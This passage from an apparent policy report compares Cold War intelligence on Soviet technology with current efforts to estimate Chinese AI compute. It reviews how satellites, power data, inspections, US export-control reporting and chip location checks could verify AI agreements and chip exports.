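The two biggest corrections came from people inside the secret programmes, Vetrov and Pasechnik. Sensors were more useful for other subjects, such as nuclear weapons and missiles. Smith explains in *CIA's Analysis of Soviet Science and Technology* that technical intelligence was the main way to assess these, because the Soviet Union was closed to most other collection. A missile test can be observed from far away, but satellite pictures don't show what a government plans to steal or what an experiment is for. Satellite pictures of Sverdlovsk became useful once émigrés had told analysts where and when to look.

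The CIA gave more precise estimates for hardware than for software, but too little evidence about Soviet software has emerged since to say which it judged more accurately. The agency knew a good deal about the programs the Soviets had copied from IBM.

The CIA seems to have overestimated how many computers the Soviets built and how soon they would have a supercomputer. But American agencies underestimated Soviet theft and the biological weapons programme, both of which the Soviets were hiding. A few cases can't establish a rule, but they are a reason to be suspicious of production figures from a rival's own factories, and not to treat a lack of evidence about a secret programme as evidence that it doesn't exist.

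### How China differs

China's computer industry is much stronger than the Soviet Union's was. Soviet factories struggled to mass-produce equipment that Soviet engineers could design, while Chinese factories are often very good at mass production. The United States recently underestimated China on both SMIC's 7 nm chips and DeepSeek. An official who lowered today's estimates of Chinese production because the CIA had overcounted Ural computers could easily make those estimates less accurate.

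Chinese developers also publish far more than Soviet ones did. In 1985 the CIA had to rely on brochures for the specifications of Soviet mainframes, but CAISI can download many Chinese models and test them itself.

Supply chains have changed too. Western export controls kept the Soviets from buying the most powerful computers, so a new Soviet mainframe was fairly good evidence of what the Soviet bloc could make. A chip with foreign parts, like Huawei's 910C, is weaker evidence of what China can make, but the foreign suppliers' sales records give analysts information that the CIA rarely had.

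The greatest difference from today may be speed. The CIA's March 1985 report used information available as of November 1984. That four-month delay did little harm when the Soviets were several years behind. But CAISI found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 was only about four months behind American models in cyber ability, so a report with the same delay would rely on information about as old as the gap is long.

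## What can satellites, power data and inspections reveal?

A data centre large enough to train a leading AI model is harder to hide than a biological weapons laboratory. It uses as much electricity as a small city, and nearly all of that electricity becomes heat that has to leave the building. Other states can look for signs of the electricity use and the heat from outside, without asking permission.

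An early survey, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), grouped ten ways of checking compliance with a future AI treaty by what they require. Five need nobody's permission: satellites and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three require the suspected state to admit inspectors, and two depend on rules about how companies build chips. The survey also listed ways to evade the first five. A state could bury its data centre or put it inside a power station, pay through shell companies, keep the team small, and make its own chips so that none pass through customs.

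### What a state can observe without consent

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) rate how feasible each method is and how soon it could be ready. They rate visible-light satellites, infrared satellites, financial intelligence and the tracking of specialists as highly feasible and possible to have ready in less than a year. The ratings cover whether a government could set up a method, not whether the method would catch a careful cheat. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state could hide AI chips too easily for an agreement to depend on finding secret data centres.

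To identify data centres in satellite images, Epoch AI looks for three things that rarely occur together at a warehouse or factory: rows of cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Cooling is the most useful sign, but only at large sites. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a data centre with 10,000 Nvidia H100s uses about 10 megawatts (MW) and fits into 2,000 square metres. It needs large cooling equipment such as cooling towers, which only 3 per cent of small and medium-sized American commercial buildings have. A 1 MW data centre can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and a 0.1 MW one fits in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software that searches satellite images for data centres found every one above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below that size.

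The main weakness of visible-light images is that they show only the outside of a building. Scher and Thiergart doubt that such images can distinguish AI data centres from others, and some of Amazon's buildings hold tens of thousands of AI chips without any obvious fans outside.

Infrared satellites can show whether a data centre is running, because its temperature changes little between day and night. But a state can disperse the heat, for example by putting the chips on the seabed, where a Chinese company already runs small commercial data centres. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) calculated how much 100,000 H100s would warm the sea if they gave off 200 MW into water 100 metres across and 10 metres deep. A current of 0.17 metres per second, which is slower than most coastal currents, would keep the warming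 below 0.3 °C, within the sea's natural variation. In a calm lake the water would warm by 0.7 to 2.4 °C, which a satellite might detect.

Repairs would be a bigger problem than heat for a state hiding a data centre underwater. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Technicians often have to unplug a connector or clean a cable by hand, which is very difficult underwater. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would find it easier to build the data centre underground or disguise it as an ordinary industrial building.

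Electricity records can reveal a large load that hardly changes between day and night, but cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories have similar loads. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some as large as 500 MW. A foreign government also needs a cooperative power company or a spy to get the records, and the records won't include a site that generates its own power. Scher and Thiergart point out that a single naval reactor can produce tens of megawatts or more.

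Agencies already use geophysical instruments to detect underground construction, but these may not show whether a tunnel is for a data centre, a railway or a missile store.

Financial records are useful because AI data centres are expensive. Epoch AI puts the capital cost at about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, so even a 100 MW site costs nearly $4 billion. But buyers can hide behind other companies, as chip smugglers have allegedly done. A foreign agency also can't easily see payments between two Chinese companies that use Chinese banks.

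Governments may detect a secret project by tracking specialists and noticing when several leave their known jobs at once. Scher and Thiergart estimate that only hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI, chip design or chip manufacturing. But a project that copies known methods may need few of these people.

### From a power supply to a number of chips

Suppose an analyst estimates from a site's substation and power lines that it has a supply of 400 MW. The analyst first divides this by the cooling overhead, the ratio of the site's total power to the power its computers use. Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and 1.4 for others. Some of the remaining power may go to ordinary processors and storage. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* allows 48 MW for these at a site of this size.

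The analyst then divides by the power each AI chip needs, including its share of the server and network. ChinaTalk's figures imply about 2 kilowatts (kW) for an Nvidia Blackwell chip, and those from Teague and colleagues imply 1.5 kW for an H100.

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply | 400 MW | 400 MW |
| Cooling overhead | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Power for all computers | 286 MW | 333 MW |
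| Ordinary processors and storage | 48 MW | 0 |
| Power for AI systems | 238 MW | 333 MW |
| Power per AI chip | 2 kW | 1.5 kW |
| Number of AI chips | 119,000 | 222,000 |

The high estimate is less than twice the low one, a narrow range compared with most estimates of Chinese chip production. But both estimates assume that the site uses its whole power supply, and a half-empty building with a large substation would have far fewer chips.

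Knowing how many chips a site has reveals little about their design. By ChinaTalk's figures, a Huawei 910C needs about 1.6 kW, nearly the same as an H100, so an analyst can't tell them apart from the power supply. Total computing power is even less certain. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that a site in Inner Mongolia with 221 MW of computing equipment has the performance of 108,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates 199,000 for an American site with 237 MW, and projects 904,000 from 395 MW in 2028. That is about 490 H100-equivalents per megawatt in Ulanqab, 840 in Omaha now and 2,290 in Omaha in 2028. An analyst who knew a site's power exactly but guessed the wrong chip could misjudge its computing power by a factor of almost five.

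A site's power supply limits how large a training run it can support. If the Ulanqab site ran at 40 per cent of its peak 8-bit speed for 90 days, it would perform about 6.6 × 10²⁶ operations, 200 times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. But the site's electricity use would reveal almost nothing about the algorithm. Two developers whose methods differed tenfold in efficiency could train very different models with the same amount of electricity.

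Power use may not show whether a site trains models or runs them. DeepSeek intends to use the Huawei chips at its planned site in Inner Mongolia to answer users' questions and has no current plans to train models on them, according to people familiar with the project cited by TechNode (2026).

### Testing the method on Chinese sites

Epoch AI has used commercial satellite images to estimate the capacity of data centres around the world, including several in China. Its staff count the cooling units, measure the fans, and compare them with the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. At one Google building in Omaha they saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow listed in the building's permit implies a capacity of 211.7 MW.

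Other estimates have been less exact. Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It once mistook air-cooled equipment at a Microsoft site for cooling towers and estimated the site's power use at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. American sites are easier to check than Chinese ones because local governments in America often publish permits.

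Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) shows how much satellite images can reveal about a Chinese data centre. Builders began clearing the land in Inner Mongolia in October 2023. Epoch AI could tell that the first building was running by June 2025 from coloured smears over its cooling fans, which appear in some images when the blades are turning. In March 2026 it saw water vapour above that building but none above another, which still had a crane over it. By May the second building's fans were turning too, and cars were parked outside. A third was running by August, which brought the site to an estimated 170 MW and 81,000 H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, that is 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

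The images did not show which chips were inside, so Epoch AI inferred from what was available at the time that Huawei was using its 910B and 910C. It also relied on a report that about 76 per cent of the racks in the area were occupied. Its estimate of the site's computing power would be about a third higher if every rack there were full. For Ulanqab, Epoch AI marks both the chips' owner and their user, ByteDance, as speculative. It assumed that each building there started running three months after builders finished its structure.

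Huawei and VNET had both announced their projects, so these sites are a reasonable test of how well a large data centre can be measured when nobody is trying to hide it, but they provide little evidence about whether a secret one could be found. By December 2026, Epoch AI's catalogue covered an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI computing power, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. Much of the rest may be at ordinary sites that Epoch AI hasn't studied yet.

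### Tracking chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart argue that governments checking compliance with an AI agreement should concentrate on chips. Developers are getting better at training one model across several distant data centres, so a state that needed 100,000 H100s could put 5,000 at each of 20 sites. Each site would use about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. Even if splitting the work raised the cost by 30 per cent, the state could afford it. More efficient algorithms would also reduce the number of chips it needed.

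Tracking chips is also more precise than inspecting data centres, most of which have nothing to do with AI. Some data centres run classified government networks that no state would want foreigners to inspect. The most advanced chips come from fewer than 20 factories, so inspectors could record each chip as it was made and follow it to its destination.

The evidence suggests, but does not prove, that a state could hide 5,000 chips. A 6 MW site is in the range where the image-searching software failed, but it missed only four sites, and intelligence agencies may have better methods. Koopmanschap and Barten think most sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents are detectable if nobody is hiding them. They can't rule out even a 100,000 H100-equivalent site if a state is trying to hide it, though a site that large would be difficult to conceal.

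Hiding 20 clusters is harder than hiding one. Suppose an agency has a 10 per cent chance of finding any given cluster. If the chances are independent, it has an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 20. They may not be independent, since a disguise that works for one cluster may work for the others, but one engineer who knew the whole plan could expose every cluster.

The state also has to get the chips without anyone noticing that they are missing. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner. They expect further work could trace many of the rest but would leave about a million unaccounted for, enough for 200 clusters of 5,000 chips each.

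The problem is worse for China, because nobody outside the country can track chips leaving SMIC's factories. Published estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ by about 600,000 chips, partly because they count different things. That many chips would fill 120 clusters. Tracking chips from the factory is therefore the better method under a treaty that includes China, but a government acting alone can't yet use it.

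Watching large sites is useful now, while no agreement limits training and developers have little reason to split up their chips. It also gives a long warning, since Horinger took 20 months to go from cleared land to its first working building. Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both chips and buildings, but accept that looking for data centres alone may work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips matter.

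### What consent would add

If a rival agreed to inspections, foreign inspectors could check its AI chips in person. In the simplest scheme that Scher and Thiergart describe, each state declares where its AI chips are. Inspectors visit, count them, check the identity of a random sample, and install cameras to make sure that nobody moves the chips. This needs no new technology and would immediately show which chips a site has, which satellite images can't do.

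Inspectors could also compare a chip's design files with a few finished chips picked at random, to check that the maker had included any required security features and no hidden way around them. This would reveal more about the chip than a teardown could. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists matching a scanned chip to its design code among the problems that still need research.

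Knowing what the chips are doing is harder. Sensors can record how much power the chips use and how much data passes between them, but an operator might disguise training as ordinary use by running it 20 per cent slower. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an inspector could read the code once while measuring the chips' power use, then watch for departures from that pattern. They also propose dividing chips into groups of about 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones leading out of it. The slow connections could carry a chatbot's answers but not the much larger flow of data needed to train a model across many groups. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code.

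Another method is to repeat part of a declared computation. The operator keeps a record of every job and supplies enough information to run part of one again. A data centre that both sides trust then runs that part and reports only whether the result matches. The checkers must recognise jobs written to fool the test and allow for small differences, because AI chips don't always produce exactly the same answer twice.

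Inspectors also have to account for nearly all of the chips' time. A site with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors verified 95 per cent of them, 3.6 million would remain unverified, more than the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported for V3's final training run.

Baker and colleagues combine such methods into six layers, each designed to eventually verify an agreement on its own. They treat satellite images only as a supplement. The estimates in years below come from Scher and Thiergart (November 2024).

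| Layer | What it would do | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Record what each chip runs | Basic versions exist; stronger ones need 1–5 years | A state might tamper with them |
| Network taps | Compare data passing between chips with the declared work | Need design and testing | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Sensors, such as power meters | Check that declared work accounts for all the computing | 1–3 years for the sensors; trusted data centres also needed | Operators may disguise their work |
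| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report violations safely | Ready now | Staff may be loyal or afraid |
| Interviews | Look for inconsistencies in what staff say | Ready now | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | In use | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The first three layers would probably reveal the most about how a site uses its chips, but they are the least ready. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten wrote that the technical measures for monitoring known chips were still unfinished.

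The layers that depend on people could start much sooner, and they are worth taking seriously because Vetrov and Pasechnik revealed what satellites had missed in the Soviet Union. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes protecting whistleblowers, including through asylum. It cites a 1992 American law that offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews, because a state could otherwise stop its employees from contacting inspectors.

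The draft by Scher and colleagues would also let members demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspected secret site, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. The draft would ban groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s use about as much power as 20 American homes, so members could not enforce that limit by satellite.

### Why states might refuse

Inspections could expose the secrets a state most wants to keep. To repeat a computation in a trusted data centre, inspectors need its code and often the model's weights, even if the data centre reports only a yes or no. If the data centre isn't secure, a rival could steal both. Those with the best algorithms may have the most to lose, because they can't take back an algorithm once a rival has copied it.

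Each side may also distrust the other's equipment. China, for example, would worry that an American sensor was sending home more than power readings. Baker and colleagues want both sides to examine every device, but neither can be sure of finding everything the other has hidden. Baker and colleagues also warn that monitoring could slow innovation and concentrate information and power in the hands of whoever runs it.

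A state's refusal to allow monitoring is hard to interpret. Teague and colleagues argue that a state would arouse suspicion if it rejected underwater microphones near its coast. But an honest state might still refuse them because they could pick up its submarines.

A government that declared all its AI sites would also be giving their locations to the countries most likely to attack them. Scher and colleagues' draft would allow members, as a last resort, to sabotage or bomb facilities that they believed were being used to develop superintelligence.

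## What can export-related reporting reveal?

A government can use its own export laws to question companies without a rival's consent. American law also applies to many foreign companies, because BIS controls chips made abroad with American technology, software or tools. TSMC may therefore have to tell BIS about a customer that has never done business in the United States.

Foundries and packaging firms can report who is designing advanced chips and how many they order. Exporters and data-centre operators can report where finished chips are and who uses them.

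### What a foundry has to find out

A foundry's customer may lie about what a chip is for. From October 2023, BIS told foundries to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the Foundry Due Diligence rule, explains why that wasn't enough. Some chips with fewer transistors are still fast enough to need a licence. A customer could also order dies just under the limit and have another company package several together. The contract might forbid the foundry from studying the design files, and even an engineer who reads them may struggle to predict the chip's speed.

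Huawei had already obtained TSMC dies through an intermediary when the new rule took effect on 16 January 2025. It works like this:

1. The foundry looks at how it will make the chip. A logic chip counts as advanced if it uses a "16/14 nm" process or a newer one, or transistors that stand up from the silicon instead of lying flat.
2. BIS presumes that every such chip is a controlled AI chip for data centres, whatever the customer says. The foundry or packaging firm has to treat it as one unless it can rebut the presumption.
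3. It can do so by showing that the designer is "approved", meaning that the government has vetted the company, or "authorised", a temporary status for designers in certain countries.
4. A foundry that packages the chip itself, outside China and other countries under an American arms embargo, can instead attest that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.
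5. If another company does the packaging, that company can give the same attestation, provided BIS has approved it.

BIS chose the process and the transistor count because a foundry can check them without trusting the customer. The foundry knows which process it is using. It estimates the count by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre, then adding the results for all the dies in the package.

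Ahmad and Wagner put the density of TSMC's N6 process at 107.7 million transistors per square millimetre. At that density, the limit of 30 billion transistors allows 279 square millimetres of silicon. A phone processor of 137 square millimetres has about 14.8 billion transistors and passes, while a single die as large as those in Huawei's 910C, at 665.6 square millimetres, has about 71.7 billion and fails. The foundry can measure a chip's area itself, without relying on the customer, who can easily lie about the chip's purpose. Few chips fill their whole area at the maximum density, so the method will tend to overestimate the count and stop some harmless chips.

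BIS began with a list of 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Google's parent company, and 24 approved packaging firms. To count as authorised, a designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in one of a group of countries, mostly American allies. It can't have a parent company in China, and it must give the foundry the information BIS requires.

Authorised status was due to become harder to get in April 2026. Designers would have had to apply for approval and could then have used the temporary status for only 180 days. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) delayed the change to 31 December 2026, partly to give officials more time to process applications.

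For each authorised designer, the foundry fills in a form with 21 yes-or-no questions. Some are simple checks, such as whether the company lacks a website or has an invalid address. Others concern hidden connections, such as a parent company in China or senior engineers who also work for an organisation on an American restricted list. The foundry must also consider whether the order is too large for the company's size and whether the customer is paying above the market price. Any "yes" is a warning sign that the foundry must investigate before it goes ahead.

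### What BIS learns about designs

Every quarter, the foundry sends BIS the completed form for each authorised designer, along with the company's name and address. For each type of controlled chip, it also gives the product name, the model number if known, and the quantity sold. The report is due about a month after the quarter ends, so BIS may not hear about a sale until four months after it happened.

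BIS therefore gets a customer list with quantities, which are useful because a teardown can't show them. If a new company in Taiwan with a dozen employees bought 500,000 large dies, officials would have good reason to ask who the real customer was. But the reports don't have to include the circuit layout or the chip's measured speed, so BIS would know much less about the design than the foundry does.

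The reports also leave out many chips. Foundries don't have to report chips from approved designers, for whom BIS relies on licensing and trade data. They also don't have to report chips that they have cleared by counting transistors. Chinese designers, which interest American officials most, can't become authorised, so a Chinese AI chip would appear in a quarterly report only if its designer had used a front company outside China. The reports may help officials detect such companies, but they can't give a general picture of Chinese chip design.

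A new interim final rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule gives foundries and packaging firms fewer ways to rebut the presumption when the designer is neither approved nor authorised. The remaining ways depend on where the designer is located and where its ultimate parent is headquartered, so a low transistor count no longer rebuts the presumption for every customer.

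A Chinese designer that can no longer use the transistor count has two main options. It can support a licence application, which would probably require it to disclose more about its chip to BIS than before, or it can take the design to a Chinese foundry without disclosing anything to BIS.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent

Most of the November rule concerns finished chips. BIS (2026) announced it on 15 November and said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule written outside the agency.

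BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley describes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies could therefore rent chips abroad that they weren't allowed to buy. In May 2026, BIS confirmed that its licence requirement for buying advanced chips applied to Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world, as *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) reports. This did not cover chips they rented.

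Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an Nvidia H100:

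989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

With their servers and networking, 760 H100s use only about 1.1 megawatts. Satellite images would almost certainly not show that a Chinese company is renting 760 of the 50,000 chips in a data centre. The operator's contracts and bills would show the rental immediately.

The rule adds up the computing at data centres that operate as a linked system, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading a customer's work over several connected buildings. It also covers chips bought for another purpose and later rented to a Chinese company. According to Morrison Foerster, operators that were already providing this much computing have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Their applications could give BIS its first systematic record of which Chinese companies rent American chips abroad.

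A Chinese developer can still do a lot of work below the threshold. Running at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, 760 H100s could repeat the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 in about 127 days. A developer could do much more by renting 700 chips from each of several unconnected companies, none of which would reach the threshold. The rule also applies only to exports, re-exports and transfers, so it doesn't seem to cover chips that an American company installs in the United States and rents to a Chinese customer. ByteDance reportedly trained its Seed models this way.

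The rule also requires licences for exporting advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick found a higher-than-normal risk that buyers in these countries would divert chips elsewhere. Buyers with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt, but the seller must report those sales to BIS.

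Officials could combine the reports with the licence records to work out how many chips have legally entered a country. Suppose the total for Malaysia came to 200,000, but the country's data centres had enough power for only 150,000. At least 50,000 chips would be in storage, waiting for a data centre to be built, or somewhere else. Chips that arrived before the rule would make the calculation harder, but investigators could use the gap to decide where to start.

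The system depends on what companies know about their customers. The data-centre requirement applies only if the exporter has "knowledge" of the prohibited use, so an exporter could profit from not finding out. The BIS rule tries to prevent this by requiring "robust due diligence", including on indirect ownership, and BIS guidance tells companies not to avoid learning inconvenient facts. But a determined buyer can put several companies between itself and the exporter, and even an honest exporter may not identify them all.

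Export-related reporting reveals little about algorithms. Like a site's power supply, a cloud company's records indicate the maximum size of any training run but not which methods the customer used. The November rule also removed the export classification for AI model weights, which had been part of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule.

### Ten ways to check on exported chips

American companies may quickly lose track of a chip once it has left the United States. Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that use them, but others pass through server makers, distributors and small resellers. Exporters have to file the details of each shipment, and BIS can use these filings to see how many chips went to a country or a buyer over time, but not how many are still there. Operators in BIS's "validated end user" programme for data centres must also keep an inventory and report twice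 a year.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), first published by IAPS, examines ten ways to find out more. It focuses on methods that BIS, exporters or outside auditors could put in place within about a year.

| Method | How it works | Already in use? | Effectiveness | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document checks | Trace a sample of chips through invoices and shipping papers | Partly | Low | Little |
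| On-site inspections | Visit and check which chips are there | Yes | High | Extensive |
| Remote video inspections | Watch through secure, fixed cameras | Partly | Medium | Moderate, for setup |
| Guided video walkthroughs | Direct the site's staff as they carry a camera | Partly | Medium | Moderate |
| Random return requests | Demand that the owner send in particular chips | No | High | Moderate |
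| Delay-based location checks | Time a chip's replies to known servers | No | High | Little |
| Enhanced customer checks | Look for hidden owners before a sale | Yes | Medium | Little |
| Audits of customer checks | Have outsiders review the exporter's work | Partly | Medium | Little |
| Line-of-business checks | Compare the stated use with the customer's business | Partly | Low | Little |
| Computing audits | Add up what a cloud company provides to each customer | No | Medium | Moderate |

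The ratings are the two researchers' judgements, not test results. "High" means that state-backed buyers, as well as shell companies and smuggling brokers, would find a method hard to evade. Only methods for checking a chip's location get that rating. The four methods for checking who is using a chip, or what for, get "medium" at best. A government can therefore expect to learn where a chip is more reliably than how it is being used.

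Smugglers have deceived inspectors before, so the high rating for on-site visits makes sense only if inspectors read the labels and also test the machines.

Random return requests would avoid most of the travel. BIS would choose serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. Suppose a company had 10,000 chips on its books and had diverted 5 per cent of them. The chance that 60 random requests would include at least one missing chip is:

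1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

Sixty chips are 0.6 per cent of the company's stock. One American supercomputing centre replaces about 0.45 per cent of its Nvidia chips each year because they fail, so the disruption would be modest. Two days may be long enough to fly a chip back from China, which is one reason Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring an established courier. Embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a replica or a swapped serial number, and BIS would need a central register of chips and their owners, which doesn't exist yet.

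The study treats audits of cloud companies as a future tool because BIS did not regulate cloud access when IAPS first published the study in August 2026. Such audits have had an obvious use since November. A Chinese customer that rented 760 H100s continuously for a 30-day month would use about 547,000 chip-hours, so a larger bill would show that it had exceeded the threshold at some point. A smaller bill would not rule that out, because the customer could have rented 3,000 chips for one week. Auditors would need daily records as well as the monthly total, and they would need to compare records from different companies because a customer can split its work among several.

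### Who would do the checking?

Avellar and Grunewald write that BIS already struggles to carry out its existing checks, mainly because of its small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the agency for the 2027 financial year. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for an AI data centre of about 12 megawatts. They write that even the full request would not close the gap between the agency's resources and its work.

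Under the study's proposal, exporters and independent auditors would therefore do much of the work, and BIS would review the riskiest cases. Software could compare customer forms with licences and shipping records and flag anything missing. But BIS has no system for accrediting these auditors. If exporters chose and paid them, as companies usually do with financial auditors, the auditors might be reluctant to find problems.

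Most of the methods start from what the owner or exporter has declared. The International Atomic Energy Agency learned the danger of this in Iraq, where its inspections of declared nuclear sites failed to detect a secret weapons programme. It later began to consider everything it knew about a country when planning inspections. BIS could likewise choose which data centres to visit based on intelligence reports, satellite images and unusual orders, as well as the companies' own paperwork.

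### Locating a chip by the speed of its replies

Delay-based location verification relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random message. The chip signs it with a secret key that no other chip has and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. The signature shows which chip replied, and the delay sets a limit on how far away it can be:

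maximum distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose a company says that its chip is in Singapore, and the chip answers a Singapore server in 2 milliseconds. If the signal went by fibre, the chip is no more than 200 kilometres away:

2 × 200 ÷ 2 = 200 km

A cautious checker would use the speed of light in air, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, in case someone had built a radio link faster than fibre. At that speed, a 2-millisecond reply means the chip is within 300 kilometres. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 17 milliseconds to reply by any route, and 26 by fibre, which rules out Hong Kong.

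The chip also needs time to sign the message, and cables rarely run straight, so the chip seems farther away than it is. If the reply took 30 milliseconds, the chip could be in Hong Kong or on a badly connected network in Singapore. A fast reply can show that a chip is not in China, but a slow one is inconclusive. The checker therefore needs servers close to where the chips are supposed to be. Parts of northern Thailand are less than 200 kilometres from China, so a server there could rule out China only if the reply took little more than a millisecond.

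Avellar and Grunewald warn that someone could cheat by taking control of a server that does the timing, or by using private high-speed lines to make a distant chip seem closer. The private lines would fool a checker who estimated distance from ordinary internet delays, but not one who assumed that signals travel at the speed of light. Copying the secret key out of a chip could do more damage, because a computer in Singapore could then answer for a chip in Shenzhen. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, consider protection against such tampering essential, since the attackers might include states.

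The method also works only when the chip is switched on and connected. It can't follow a chip through a warehouse or on a ship, and smugglers may divert chips before anyone installs them. If a chip never replies, officials don't learn where it is, and they would have to work out whether it was smuggled, has broken or is waiting for a building to house it. A chip's location also doesn't reveal who is using it. A chip in Singapore would pass every location check even if a company in Beijing were renting it.

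The cost is small. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. Engineers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own, which will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips. But Nvidia has presented its software as optional, and smugglers have no reason to use it.

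The Chip Security Act would require location checks for advanced AI chips exported from the United States. It doesn't prescribe a particular technique. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026, and it was still a bill when Avellar and Grunewald discussed it.

Reliable location checks could also make some export restrictions unnecessary. O'Gara and colleagues argue that a government worried about smuggling through third countries might keep allowing sales there if it could tell where the chips ended up. Malaysia and Singapore are obvious candidates. The November rule instead required licences first, but BIS could relax the requirement for buyers whose chips regularly pass location checks.

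### What restrictions hide

BIS can collect reports only from companies that are subject to American law and have some reason to obey it. SMIC doesn't tell BIS how many Ascend dies it makes, and timing how quickly Nvidia's chips reply to a server provides no information about Huawei's. If tighter controls push a Chinese designer from TSMC to SMIC, the United States may limit which chips the designer can make but lose the ability to track its production.

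Huawei's history suggests the loss is large. The highest estimate of how many Ascend dies it obtained from TSMC is about one and a half times the lowest. For the number of chips it could make in 2025 with dies from SMIC, the highest estimate is about seven times the lowest, if Kessler's ceiling referred only to those chips. TSMC also has exact records, which a government can request even if the public never sees them.

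Evidence about China's supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has also become weaker. While Samsung could still legally sell HBM to Chinese customers, its shipments gave analysts a reasonable starting point. Since the United States restricted those sales, distributors' revenue has been the main clue to how much HBM is smuggled. If CXMT eventually supplies all of Huawei's HBM, analysts will lose that clue too.

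Legal sales leave much better records. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allows chips such as Nvidia's H200 to go to China under certain conditions. Shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States, which requires counting both. An outside laboratory in the United States has to test every shipment before it leaves. The Chinese buyer must also screen its customers to keep prohibited organisations from using the chips remotely. BIS should therefore know how many H200s it has allowed into China far more precisely than it knows how many Ascends Huawei has made. It will have much more trouble finding out what happens to the H200s after they arrive, because it depends on the buyer to do the screening.

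China still depends on foreign suppliers despite the controls, and those suppliers' records can provide information about its chip industry. SMIC's lithography machines came from abroad, and such machines need spare parts and software updates for years. An order for parts can suggest which machines are running and how heavily they are used. Companies that sell chip-design software usually control access with licence keys, so they can tell which customers renew. Analysts already use equipment sales to estimate SMIC's output and could combine them with these records.

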